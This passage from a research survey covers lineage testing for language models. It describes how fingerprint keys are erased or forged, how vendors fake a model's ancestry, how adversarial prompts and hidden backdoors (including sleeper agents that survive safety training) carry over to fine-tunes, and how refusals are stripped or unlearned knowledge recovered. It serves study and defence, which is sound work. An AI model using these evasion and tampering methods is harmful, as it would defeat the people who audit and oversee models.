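A search through a large catalogue justifies a low prior, because nearly all the candidates are unrelated to the suspect. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a match from even the best method is wrong ten times out of eleven. A declared parent justifies a much higher prior, though nobody has measured how often such declarations are false. The bottom row shows that TRAP is nearly useless for checking a declaration that the tester already believes, because neither result changes the probability much.

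By the same arithmetic, precision depends on the share of pairs that are related, so a test's precision in real use can differ from its precision on a benchmark. Half the pairs in Cisco's benchmark are related. If only one in ten were, the same error rates would reduce the toolkit's precision from 98% to about 85%.

These calculations use only the verdict and ignore how far the score was above the threshold. A cosine similarity of 0.995, when unrelated models stay below 0.015, is much stronger evidence than a score that barely passes. But benchmarks have too few trials to measure how much stronger. If a method makes no false matches in n independent trials, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 1,650 trials that is 0.18%, and at that rate a match would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 only to about 36%. Any confidence beyond that has to come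 from an argument about why separate training runs don't arrive at the same weights.

The false-positive rate also depends on where the suspect came from, if not from the tested model. LeaFBench's 1% applies to models from other families. A weight comparison will almost always match a suspect that descends from a sibling of the tested model or from its pretrained base, so a match does little to rule out those origins. For example, when LeaFBench tested Llama-2 as the candidate parent, the parameter-distribution method had the same AUC and the same measure of separation for the pretrained and chat versions.

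Testing many candidates also raises the chance of a false match. If a tester compares a suspect with 50 unrelated models at a 1% false-positive rate, and the errors are independent, there is a 39% chance of at least one false match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a method that returns a set of likely relatives and controls the error for the set as a whole. With 2 true relatives among 50 candidates and a permitted error rate of 5%, the method achieved 96% coverage of the true relatives, and the sets contained 2.1 models on average.

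### When a second test counts as new evidence

If two tests make their mistakes independently, the tester can multiply the odds by both tests' multipliers. For example, if TRAP and MET both match a suspect with a prior probability of 10%, their multipliers of 22.7 and 35.6 together raise the probability to 98.9%.

But the tests may make the same mistakes. An unrelated model that learned from the candidate parent's answers might resemble it in both tests. In an invented example, MET matches 80% of the derivatives that TRAP correctly matches, but also half of the unrelated models that TRAP wrongly matches. After a match by TRAP, a match by MET then multiplies the odds that the model is a derivative by only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which raises the probability from 72% to 80%. Repeating one test several times, as someone did with Agentaus 1, is an extreme case of shared mistakes.

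Two tests are useful together when no single innocent explanation would account for both results. Models trained on the same text can give similar answers, but that doesn't make their weights line up if they were trained separately. A shared random seed can produce similar weights without reproducing the order of another developer's training data. A copied model card can name the wrong parent without affecting the weights.

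Similarity tests can't show that two models are parent and child rather than siblings, no matter how many of the tests agree. That takes other evidence, such as training records or dated checkpoints.

### Two methods applied to Nemotron

In August 2026, Chang and colleagues used two quite different methods to test whether differences in the starting weights of NVIDIA's Nemotron models were still visible after NVIDIA's further training. The documented starting weights are Qwen's, Llama's or NVIDIA's own.

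Cisco's toolkit compared the weights of models in a catalogue of 184. The company VAIL compared the behaviour of models in a catalogue of 1,159, by running fixed input through each model and summarising how its output scores depend on that input. For every Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in each catalogue, 15 for Cisco and 100 for VAIL, and calculated the share that were Qwen models. They divided this by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue to get an "enrichment". A value of 1 means that Qwen models appear on the list as often as chance would predict.

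| Starting weights | Average Qwen share, Cisco | Range, Cisco | Average Qwen share, VAIL | Range, VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 7–33% | 28.1% | 0–54% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 7–33% | 20.4% | 1–38% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0% | 3.9% | 0–18% |
| Whole catalogue, for comparison | 12.0% | | 14.9% | |

For the Qwen-based models, the enrichment was 1.74 under Cisco's method and 1.89 under VAIL's. Across all Nemotron models, the figures were 1.27 and 1.46, though the 95% confidence interval for Cisco's just included 1. Among Meta's models, the enrichment for Qwen under VAIL's method was 0.15, so the result doesn't simply reflect how many Qwen models the catalogue contains.

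Both methods also put the three groups in the expected order. To check whether this was luck, the researchers randomly reassigned the models to groups 100,000 times. No random assignment matched the real ordering under Cisco's method (p = 0.00001), and one did under VAIL's (p = 0.00002).

This is good evidence that traces of Qwen survive in the group as a whole. It can't establish the parent of any single Nemotron model, because the groups overlap. Under Cisco's method, models built on Qwen and models built on NVIDIA's own weights had exactly the same range, from 1 to 5 Qwen models among the 15 neighbours. Under VAIL's, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours at all. No cut-off would sort the models correctly. (The direct comparison of a model with its declared parent is a stronger test, which this study didn't set out to perform.)

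The labels came from NVIDIA's documentation, so the study shows that the measurements agree with the record but doesn't check the record independently. Several of the models belong to the same development series, so the sample is less varied than its size would imply. Some of the similarity may also come from something other than inherited weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain why VAIL found more Qwen neighbours than expected for models built on NVIDIA's own weights while Cisco found no excess. Chang and colleagues consider this explanation but say that their data can't distinguish it from differences between the catalogues.

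### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

The 2024 dispute over Llama3-V is a better example of how to prove a single link, because several kinds of evidence agreed and each ruled out an innocent explanation for another.

On 29 May a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates announced Llama3-V, a model that can interpret images. Other developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest had built with researchers at Tsinghua University. *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, by Java Tech Enthusiast, reports that the model definition files matched line by line except for variable names. MiniCPM's checkpoint ran in Llama3-V's code after somebody renamed the checkpoint's variables to match.

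That much could have come from reusing open-source code, which was Huawei's explanation for the copyright notice in Pangu. The similarity between the weights was harder to explain. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between the two sets of weights followed a bell curve centred near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. Separately trained weights would not be so close. Adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights would produce such differences, and when someone did this, the resulting model behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

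The most unusual evidence concerned the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. ECNS (2024) reports that ModelBest's team had spent months scanning and labelling the characters by hand and had never published the data. Llama3-V could still read the characters. On 1,000 images, Llama3-V and ModelBest's model gave identical answers 87% of the time, far more often than any other pair in the comparison.

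The errors are more informative than the overall agreement. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, with 182 in common. If the mistakes had been unrelated, the two models would have shared about 46. Some overlap beyond that is normal, because some characters are hard for any model. But both models must have been right on 752 images, so about 118 of their 870 identical answers were identical mistakes. Two models that had learned to read the characters separately would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer so often.

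The private data also shows which model descended from the other. Llama3-V's developers had no access to the labelled images, so their model must have got the ability from MiniCPM. Training on MiniCPM's answers could have passed on both the ability and the mistakes, but it would not explain the near-identical weights. No one has measured the false-positive rate of any of these tests, but an innocent explanation would have to account for the code, the weights and the shared mistakes at once.

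The developers first argued that their work came before MiniCPM and that they had reused only its tokenizer. They then apologised and took the model down, but they admitted less than the evidence showed. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* quotes them as saying that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. Without weights to compare, that admission would not have settled whether their model was derived from MiniCPM.

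### What Cisco accepts as proof

Cisco attaches an evidence standard to its Model Provenance Constitution. Any one of three kinds of evidence can establish a link:

- documentation from the organisation that released the model, naming the parent and the method of derivation
- verification of the checkpoints, by matching hashes, comparing the models layer by layer or running a script that reproduces the derivation
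- authoritative analysis by a third party, either peer-reviewed or widely cited.

A shared architecture or a similar name is never enough to establish lineage. When the evidence is ambiguous, the Constitution treats two models as independent. Cisco argues that a false positive does immediate harm, for example by leading to a licensing accusation, while manual reviews, licence audits and forensic work are likely to catch a false negative later.

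The line between statistics and verification is not entirely clear. Chang and colleagues say that statistical similarity between weights can't establish a link on its own, yet a layer-by-layer comparison also measures similarity. A sensible reading is that a high score from a toolkit should prompt an investigation, and that investigators must then show which layers match and rule out other explanations. Zhang and colleagues also warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation.

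A company's documentation of which model it fine-tuned deserves less trust in a safety argument than in a licence dispute, because the company may gain from naming a well-tested parent. The company's claim needs support from hashes, signatures or a comparison of the weights.

Recording an unproven link as "independent" works when a company wants to inherit a safety claim, because the link then earns no credit. It is the wrong default when someone is looking for an inherited flaw. Suppose wrongly crediting a model with its parent's tests is 50 times as bad as repeating those tests unnecessarily. Relying on the link then makes sense only if the probability of descent is above 50/51, or 98%, so the 92% from a match by the parameter-distribution method would not be enough. Now suppose missing an inherited backdoor is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary check. The check is then worthwhile whenever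 the probability of descent is above 1/51, or 2%, which includes the 8% that remains after a negative result from TRAP. When looking for inherited flaws, it is therefore safer to record an unproven link as "unknown".

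## How easily fingerprints are removed or forged

The error rates in the previous section come from models whose makers weren't trying to mislead a tester. Someone who has taken a model without permission has a reason to remove evidence of its origin, and a vendor might fake that evidence to get credit for another company's safety tests.

### Ten query-based schemes against a hostile operator

Designers usually check that their keys survive ordinary fine-tuning and unusual instructions. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, instead assume an operator who has the weights, sells access to the model and wants every ownership test to fail. The operator knows how the scheme works but not which secret prompts the owner chose, and can change either the weights or the answers. Customers must still get good answers, and the operator has no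 other model of the same quality, because someone who had one could reword every answer with it but would have little reason to steal. Three of the paper's five authors also designed Perinucleus keys, one of the schemes it attacks.

The tests covered ten fingerprinting schemes on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models of roughly 1 and 8 billion parameters. The success rate is the share of the owner's test prompts that stopped giving a recognisable result. Quality is measured on four benchmarks, relative to the unaltered model.

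| Type of scheme | Schemes | Success rate | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted prompt and response | Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, Implicit Fingerprints, FPEdit | 100% | About 10% or less |
| Planted facts about invented novels | EditMF | 94% | Almost none |
| Prompts found by optimisation | ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | 100% | Almost none |
| Preference for certain words on one subject | Domain-specific watermark | 65% | 8% |

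Most planted keys are vulnerable because the test requires one exact response, which the model gives with noticeably high confidence. Optimised prompts look like gibberish, so an operator can refuse them without inconveniencing customers.

These are the highest success rates, and some depend on how strictly the owner checks. When the owner accepted the set response anywhere in the answer, the success rate was 95% against Chain & Hash and about 90% against FPEdit. The 94% rate against EditMF was for a Qwen model, and the rate for a Llama model was about 70%.

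The domain-specific watermark designed by Gloaguen and colleagues also held up better than the 65% figure suggests. A test prompt counted as a failure if its p-value was 0.01 or more, so about 35 of every 100 prompts still gave a p-value below 0.01, compared with about 1 in 100 for an unrelated model. An owner who can send 100 prompts would therefore still recognise the model easily, although the operator might work out the subject from so many questions and block questions about it.

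Nasery and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Secret prompts should be indistinguishable from ordinary requests.
- The planted response shouldn't stand out in the model's probabilities.
- The test shouldn't depend on the model reciting a memorised answer.
- Keys should be independent of each other, and nobody should be able to discover them by prompting the model.

### Erasing keys by further training

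An operator can also try to remove keys from the weights permanently. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of key (Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, and one using tokens that models rarely see in training) in three 7-billion-parameter models. They then retrained each model on 900 examples, without using any knowledge of the secret prompts. In all nine combinations of key and model, the share of working keys fell from 100% to 0%.

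The main measure of damage was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Perplexity rose in the models with Instructional Fingerprinting keys, from 4.8 to 7.3 for Llama-2 and from 4.3 to 9.1 for AmberChat. It fell in the models with the other two kinds of key, probably because planting the keys had damaged the models and retraining repaired some of the damage. Scores on reading and reasoning benchmarks dropped only slightly.

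Simpler methods were less reliable. In Llama-2, every Instructional Fingerprinting key survived training on 6,000 ordinary conversations, and at least half survived pruning. Merging the model with a mathematics model removed all the Instructional Fingerprinting keys but left more than half of the Chain & Hash keys. But training on 300 ordinary examples erased every Chain & Hash key. *KinGuard* (2026), which promotes a rival design, also found no Chain & Hash keys left after two passes of ordinary fine-tuning.

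One erasure can work on many copies of a model. The researchers trained it once, as a small adapter for the original base model, and added the adapter to models with different keys. The adapter removed every key in most cases but left 37.5% of the rare-token keys.

### How designers have responded

Russinovich and colleagues tested Chain & Hash against an operator who rewords text with GPT-4o. Rewording the questions reduced the detection rate from 99% to 79%. Rewording the answers reduced it to two keys in ten, the minimum their rule requires. They argue that an operator would have to pay for rewording on every request, and that anyone with a model good enough to do the rewording could use it instead of the stolen one. This argument doesn't apply to the attacks by Nasery and colleagues, which don't need a second model of comparable quality.

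Other designers have moved away from fixed responses. Xu and colleagues plant ordinary news texts and look for raised probabilities, but they say they don't know whether their method withstands MEraser. *ForgetMark* (2026) trains a model to give unusually low probability to certain answers to natural questions. Its method follows three of the four recommendations, but the tester needs some access to the model's probabilities.

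Keeping the keys secret seems to matter more than the exact design of the fingerprint. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested an attacker who had half of the owner's keys and trained an adapter against them. The leaked keys eventually stopped working altogether, while the unleaked ones retained more of the evidence, especially when it was spread over eight groups of prompts instead of four.

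*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found something similar for a fingerprint that nobody planted. An attacker who knew the whole method fine-tuned the model to look unrelated on a set of test inputs. Similarity on those inputs fell almost to −1, the lowest possible score, but it fell much less on inputs the attacker hadn't seen. Doubling the strength of the attack on Falcon3-7B barely reduced similarity on the unseen inputs any further, and it substantially damaged the model. Testers should therefore keep some test inputs unpublished and replace the ones already used.

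### Disguising the weights

Nasery and colleagues didn't attack methods that compare weights, so most of the evidence on those methods comes from their designers. The designers have tried two attacks, rearranging the weights and retraining them.

Rearranging a model's weights takes almost no effort and defeats a naive comparison. When Thakur and Khoury disguised models this way, the AUC of raw cosine similarity fell to 0.80. The AUC of a measure based on the size of the difference between the weights fell to 0.50 after reordering and to 0.0 after strong rescaling, meaning that it ranked every unrelated model above every true derivative. Their own signature kept an AUC of 1.0, as did a method that realigns the two models first.

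Retraining a model's weights to defeat a robust fingerprint test seems to ruin the model before it hides which model it came from. *SELF* measures the distance between fingerprints built from the attention weights and calls two models related if it is below 24. Zhang, Xu and Zheng fine-tuned Llama-2-7B specifically to increase its distance from the original, but its language ability collapsed while the distance was still below 17. This agrees with the HuRef result, where benchmark scores fell to chance as the similarity dropped.

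They also tried to make Llama-2-7B pass for a relative of Qwen2.5-7B. The distance to Qwen fell only from 57 to 53, while the distance to the real parent was still about 6. Perplexity on one standard text collection reached 4,071, well above the researchers' limit of 60. A longer attack might do better, since these runs lasted at most 15 steps.

A modifier can also move copied weights into a different architecture. Liu and colleagues note that most methods can't run in this case because they require matching dimensions. Comparing all pairs of layers still exposed the Mistral weights inside SOLAR. Weight comparison can't detect copying if the modifier distils the model into newly initialised weights, but this requires a training run.

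### Claiming a false ancestor

Now suppose that a vendor wants the test to succeed because it has built its product on a cheap, untested model and claims that the product descends from a well-tested one. The vendor can name the well-tested model in the hub field, choose a product name that suggests the connection, and instruct its model to introduce itself accordingly, all for free.

Imitating the other model's answers takes a little more work. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, trained small adapters that make a weak model answer like a larger one. They assumed that the vendor knows the testing method and the kind of questions, but not the exact questions. The three tests in the table check whether a service runs the model it names. Each cell gives the weak model's pass rate before and after training, with the genuine model's rate in brackets.

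| Weak model and its target | LLMmap | Style classifier | MET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B posing as 7B | 12% → 95% (92%) | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 23% (100%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B posing as 7B | 4% → 76% (81%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 33% → 40% (97%) |
| Phi-3 3.8B posing as 14B | 6% → 80% (91%) | 29% → 64% (77%) | 43% → 60% (97%) |

Before the training, a pass on LLMmap multiplied the odds that a service was running the real Gemma 7B by 92/12, or nearly 8. Afterwards, the imitation passed slightly more often than the real model, so a pass was no longer evidence that the service was running the real one.

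LLMmap was harder to fool when a model imitated one from another family. Gemma 2B never passed as Qwen2-7B, and Qwen2-1.5B passed as Gemma 7B only 6% of the time. But both fooled the style classifier at least 95% of the time.

The researchers explain why a narrow set of questions is easy to fake. For one weight matrix, let R be the difference between the strong model and the weak one, and r the rank of the adapter. Let λᵢ measure how much the test questions vary along the i-th direction inside the model, from largest to smallest. The best adapter's average squared error is then bounded:

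error ≤ ‖R‖² · Σ λᵢ, summed over i > r

If the questions vary in only ten directions, a rank-16 adapter can match the strong model exactly on them, because every λ in the sum is zero. This analysis covers a single matrix, not a whole model, but it shows why answers to more varied questions are harder to fake.

The imitation copies the larger model's manner but not its ability. The disguised Gemma 2B scored 9% on school mathematics problems, compared with 50% for the real Gemma 7B. Ordinary benchmarks would reveal that fraud, but not one where the vendor's product is about as capable as the model the vendor claims it descends from.

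A vendor could also leave its model unchanged and choose test inputs that make unrelated models look alike. In the SELF experiments, REEF's similarity between Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models was at most 0.24 on one set of questions, but 0.59 to 0.68 on film-review sentences. The researchers also raised the HuRef similarity between Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% by searching for suitable input tokens. The tester should therefore choose the inputs and run the same ones on control models.

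Access to the weights allows a much stronger test of the vendor's claim. The tester can compare them with the claimed ancestor's weights, and the SELF experiments suggest that forging a similarity between the two would wreck the model. But a dishonest vendor could hand over a genuine derivative and deploy something else. The tester therefore also needs hashes of the files in service, or at least a comparison of the supplied model's answers with the live product's.

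Embedded keys that nobody has used before are the best evidence when the tester has only query access. A vendor that never had the claimed ancestor can't know the correct responses to them, and can't learn them by copying the ancestor's general style. The tester needs the base model's developer to cooperate, and has to rule out a service that forwards prompts to the real model. Once a key is public, any vendor can train its response into an unrelated model.

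### Hiding a later modification

A vendor may name the right ancestor but omit later changes, such as fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals. Most lineage tests can't reveal the omission, because the claimed descent is true. The fingerprint keys may still work, the style of the answers may hardly change, and the weights may stay nearly identical to the ancestor's. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that attributing a model to a parent doesn't certify that the model behaves well.

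A hash match is the strongest evidence against a hidden change, provided the evaluators recorded the hashes of the files they tested. The tester has to check adapters, settings and the tokenizer as well as the main weights, because a vendor can load an adapter without changing the weight files.

The hashes won't match if the vendor openly fine-tuned the model. The tester can then subtract the tested weights from the deployed ones, but the difference doesn't show whether the declared training caused all of it. The rank of the difference can reveal an undeclared second adapter. Otherwise, the tester needs saved checkpoints or signed attestations for each step, or has to rerun the safety tests on the deployed model.

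*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's descendants by the internal pattern associated with refusing requests. For two variants whose makers had broken the safeguards, similarity to the parent fell to about 0.5, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. A middling score could therefore prompt a closer look at how the model refuses requests. The method needs the weights, and two variants are too few to show how often it would miss tampering.

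| Evidence | Against a false ancestor | Against a hidden later change |
|---|---|---|
| Hub field, product name, the model's own account | None | None |
| Style of answers, or a published set of questions | Weak | Weak |
| Embedded keys never used before | Strong, unless the service forwards prompts | Weak |
| Comparison of weights handed to the tester | Strong, if the same weights are in service | Shows a difference, but not its cause or effect |
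| Hashes matching the evaluators' files | Strong, if the same files are in service | Strong, if the hashes cover adapters and settings |

### What a missing match is worth

Failing to find a match is good evidence against descent only if the test would probably have detected a real derivative. Suppose a suspect model has a 50% prior probability of descending from a model with ten Chain & Hash keys, and the tester requires two matches. If each key has a 90% chance of still working in a derivative, failing the test practically rules out descent.

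If the operator of a derivative would have removed the keys so thoroughly that each works only 5% of the time, a real derivative passes the test just 9% of the time. Failing therefore lowers the probability that the model is a derivative only from 50% to 48%. An unrelated model still passes about 1 time in 22,000, so a pass multiplies the odds by roughly 1,900 and raises the probability to 99.9%, provided nobody could have forged the keys.

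This reasoning reverses when the vendor wants its model to inherit an ancestor's safety claim, because the vendor then has good reason to preserve evidence of that ancestry. If unused keys fail, that should count against the vendor's claim, unless tests on known derivatives show that ordinary fine-tuning often erases them. A match in style is weak evidence, because the vendor could have produced it on purpose.

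## Which flaws and safeguards pass from a base model to its derivatives

Proof that a model descends from a well-tested base helps a safety argument only if descent predicts behaviour, and it predicts some kinds of behaviour much better than others. Derivatives usually inherit the base model's weaknesses, because ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to remove them. They often inherit its safeguards too, but anyone who has the weights can remove those, and careless fine-tuning sometimes removes them as well. As *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* points out, a child's training starts from its parent's weights, so this kind of inheritance runs only from parent to child.

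### Adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is an input worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) measured how well such prompts found on a public model work on its fine-tunes. They took eight chat models with refusal training and fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets of general instructions, programming or mathematics.

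Prompts found on Llama-2-7B and its descendant Vicuna worked in 40.2% of cases on fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B. On fine-tunes of the other seven models, the same prompts worked 0.6% to 21.8% of the time. The lowest rate was on fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B, which has the same developer as Llama-2-7B and a similar name but shares none of its weights.

Attacks on a fine-tuned model still work less often when the attacker knows only its base model. With one basic method, prompts found on the base worked on 9–40% of requests to its fine-tunes, depending on the base, compared with 30–70% for prompts found on each fine-tune's own weights.

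Tan and colleagues designed a stronger attack to carry over to fine-tunes, and it succeeded 63–89% of the time on average. Quantising the fine-tuned model made little difference, and a further round of refusal training lowered the success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points. But the attack also worked on many fine-tunes of unrelated models, often more than 60% of the time, so a different ancestry gives less protection against stronger attacks. Prompts found on Qwen-7B even worked better against fine-tunes of a DeepSeek model than against fine-tunes of Qwen-7B.

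Models from the same family can share weaknesses even if neither descends from the other. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Text optimised against Qwen3-4B succeeded in 48–61% of cases on that model, 25–36% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 2–8% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study used only 20 pairs of tasks, but the result is consistent with those of query-based lineage tests, which also do not reliably separate siblings from descendants.

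Older work on text classifiers found that weaknesses often, but not always, survive fine-tuning. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) studied real fine-tuning chains on Hugging Face and found that weaknesses carried over from the upstream model to the downstream one at an average rate of 78.57%. But in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022), triggers found on a pretrained model were barely more effective than random ones after ordinary fine-tuning, because training had drastically shifted the internal representation that the triggers targeted. Inheritance therefore depends on how much fine-tuning changes the part of the model where the weakness lies.

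Tan and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without any adversarial wording. Nearly all of the fine-tuned models still refused them, as their parents had. A company that reran only this test on its derivative would see that the refusals had survived but miss the inherited vulnerability to adversarial wording.

Publishing a model's lineage therefore creates a security risk, because attackers learn which public model to practise on. Hiding the base model's name gives limited protection, because lineage tests can often identify it. Tan and colleagues propose that developers secretly reorder and rescale the base model's weights before fine-tuning. In tests on four base models, this cut the success rate of their attack from 67–89% to 18–31%. The size of the effect is surprising, because the rearranged model gives exactly the same answers as the original until fine-tuning begins.

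### Planted backdoors

The survival rates of embedded keys are also evidence about how well malicious backdoors persist. Most Perinucleus keys survived ordinary fine-tuning, but MEraser's retraining removed all three kinds of key it was tested on. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 "sleeper agents" study as evidence that backdoors can also survive safety training.

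Lineage helps most in finding backdoors that somebody added during fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and split the difference into separate directions:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each σᵢ is the size of one change, and uᵢ is the direction in which it pushes the model's activations. The method takes the 20 largest changes from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the software records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any conversation with a similarity outside the recorded range.

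False alarms become rarer as the software sees more conversations. If all n conversations are of the same kind, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting the record high for a given direction, and the same chance of setting the record low. For t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after 100,000 conversations the rate is at most about 2.6%.

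Zhong and Raghunathan tested five models that other researchers had poisoned during refusal training, so that a secret trigger switched off the refusals. With the base weights, their method flagged 99–100% of the harmful prompts that contained the trigger, with false alarms below 2%. Without the base weights, they had to analyse the fine-tuned weights directly, and the method flagged 7%, 43%, 45%, 100% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts. The false alarm rate was about 10%, so the method did no better than chance on the worst of the five models.

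Zhong and Raghunathan's method had its weakest result with the base weights on a LoRA model with several triggers, where it flagged 27% of prompts and 67% of completed responses. They think this happened because some trigger words, such as "2024", were common in the ordinary conversations.

Two papers from November 2026 also start from the difference between a fine-tune and its base. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the difference into words. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method included a word naming the backdoor in its first ten words. They found ways to evade each type of method, but the evasions that worked against methods that read weights failed against those that compare activations or outputs, so a careful tester would use both. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught all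 50 backdoored models in one run and flagged none of six clean ones. All the models were small, and with only six clean ones, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 39%.

All these comparisons miss a backdoor inherited from the base model, because it is in both sets of weights and subtracting one from the other cancels it. A clean result means that the fine-tuning probably added no backdoor. To find an inherited one, the tester has to examine the base model itself, preferably by comparing it with its own parent.

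### How much refusal survives

Refusal is the safeguard with the most evidence, and whether it passes to a derivative depends on whether anybody is trying to remove it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to fine-tuning on harmful data and direct changes to the model's internal activations. For each combination of model and modification, they tried 40 settings, rejected any that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, and kept the one that did the most damage to the model's safeguards.

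Harmfulness scores range from 0 to 1 and reflect whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. All 21 models scored 0.74 or higher under at least one of the modifications, including five versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Hossain and colleagues note that designers often report defences that withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while independent testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred.

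That is the worst case, and most people who fine-tune a model aren't aiming for it. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested published fine-tunes of small Llama and Qwen models on 15 benchmarks and compared each with the instruction-tuned model of its family. The table gives the change in points out of 100, and a minus sign always means the derivative did worse. The score in the last column falls when a model refuses more harmless requests.

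| Derivative | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14 | −30 | −1 |
| Llama: Instruct-v2-FC | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| Llama: code-instruct | −3 | −2 | +13 |
| Llama: CyberXP_Agent | −2 | +16 | +10 |
| Llama: Abliterated | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Llama: APIGen-FC | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | +6 | +12 | −1 |
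| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | −13 | −16 | −9 |
| Qwen: hh_harmful | −3 | +3 | −19 |
| Qwen: DynaGuard | 0 | −4 | −23 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18 | +8 | −30 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but the average is 3.1 points without the raw pretrained Llama. That model scored 17 points below the instruction-tuned version because it never had the refusal training. It is an ancestor of the instruction-tuned version, so its lower score isn't a loss from fine-tuning. The four Qwen derivatives were 0.7 points safer on average than their base.

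Neither average would help someone assess a particular model. Most of the derivatives changed by six points or less, but Aegis-SFT-DPO and Sushi-Coder lost 13 or 14. Aegis-SFT-DPO scored much like the raw pretrained Llama, so its developer may have started from that model, which had little safeguard to pass on. A lineage record that said only "Llama-3.2-1B family" would not show which model the developer started from.

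Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which showed the biggest improvement, refused more harmful requests than its base but also far more harmless ones. The "Abliterated" model lost only two points, even though its name refers to a technique for deleting refusals. Either the edit barely worked on this model or the benchmarks didn't detect its effect, so a small change in score isn't enough to show that a model is safe when its declared history includes the removal of refusals.

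Han and Takahashi chose their small panel partly for variety and deliberately included unsafe models. They also used fixed prompts, so the scores don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. Tan and colleagues' harmless fine-tunes kept their refusals nearly intact. Together, the results suggest that refusal of plain requests often survives ordinary fine-tuning with modest losses, but they don't make that safe to assume.

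When a model loses a safeguard, it usually still has the ability that the safeguard suppressed. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. By comparing it with its base model and adjusting its activations, they recovered 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology and 39% on the equivalent test for cybersecurity. Having both the base model and its derivative therefore helps people undo safeguards as well as detect backdoors.

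Shared descent also lets some repairs transfer between models. Han and Takahashi computed a small correction from the instruction-tuned Llama and added it to the weights of every model in the Llama group. Safety scores rose by 8.5 points on average, more than they had fallen during fine-tuning, with little change in how the models handled harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the correction also raised safety above the base model's level, but with a sharper trade-off between safety and usefulness.

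### Refusal vectors as fingerprints

One measurement bears on both ancestry and safeguards. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* identifies a model's family by how its activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. For each layer ℓ, the method averages the activations over each set of prompts, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1:

r_ℓ = (μ_ℓ,harmful − μ_ℓ,harmless) / ‖μ_ℓ,harmful − μ_ℓ,harmless‖

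The tester averages the refusal vector over the middle layers and rescales it to get a model's fingerprint, then compares two models' fingerprints by cosine similarity.

In a test of 76 published derivatives from six base families, the closest base was the correct one every time. Similarity to the base was 0.97–0.99 for quantised copies, 0.80–0.96 for adapters, 0.68–0.93 for fine-tunes and 0.67–0.79 for merges. The two variants with broken safeguards scored lower, at about 0.5.

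Other modifications also lower the score, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model has lost safety training or been tampered with. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored only about 0.3 against other derivatives of the same base, lower than the models with broken safeguards scored against other derivatives of their own bases.

A close match between a derivative's refusal direction and its base model's is not good evidence that the derivative kept the base's safeguards. Han and Takahashi measured refusal directions in their own models and found only a weak link between similarity to the base and overall loss of performance. Sushi-Coder lost 13 points on safety even though its refusal direction closely matched the base's.

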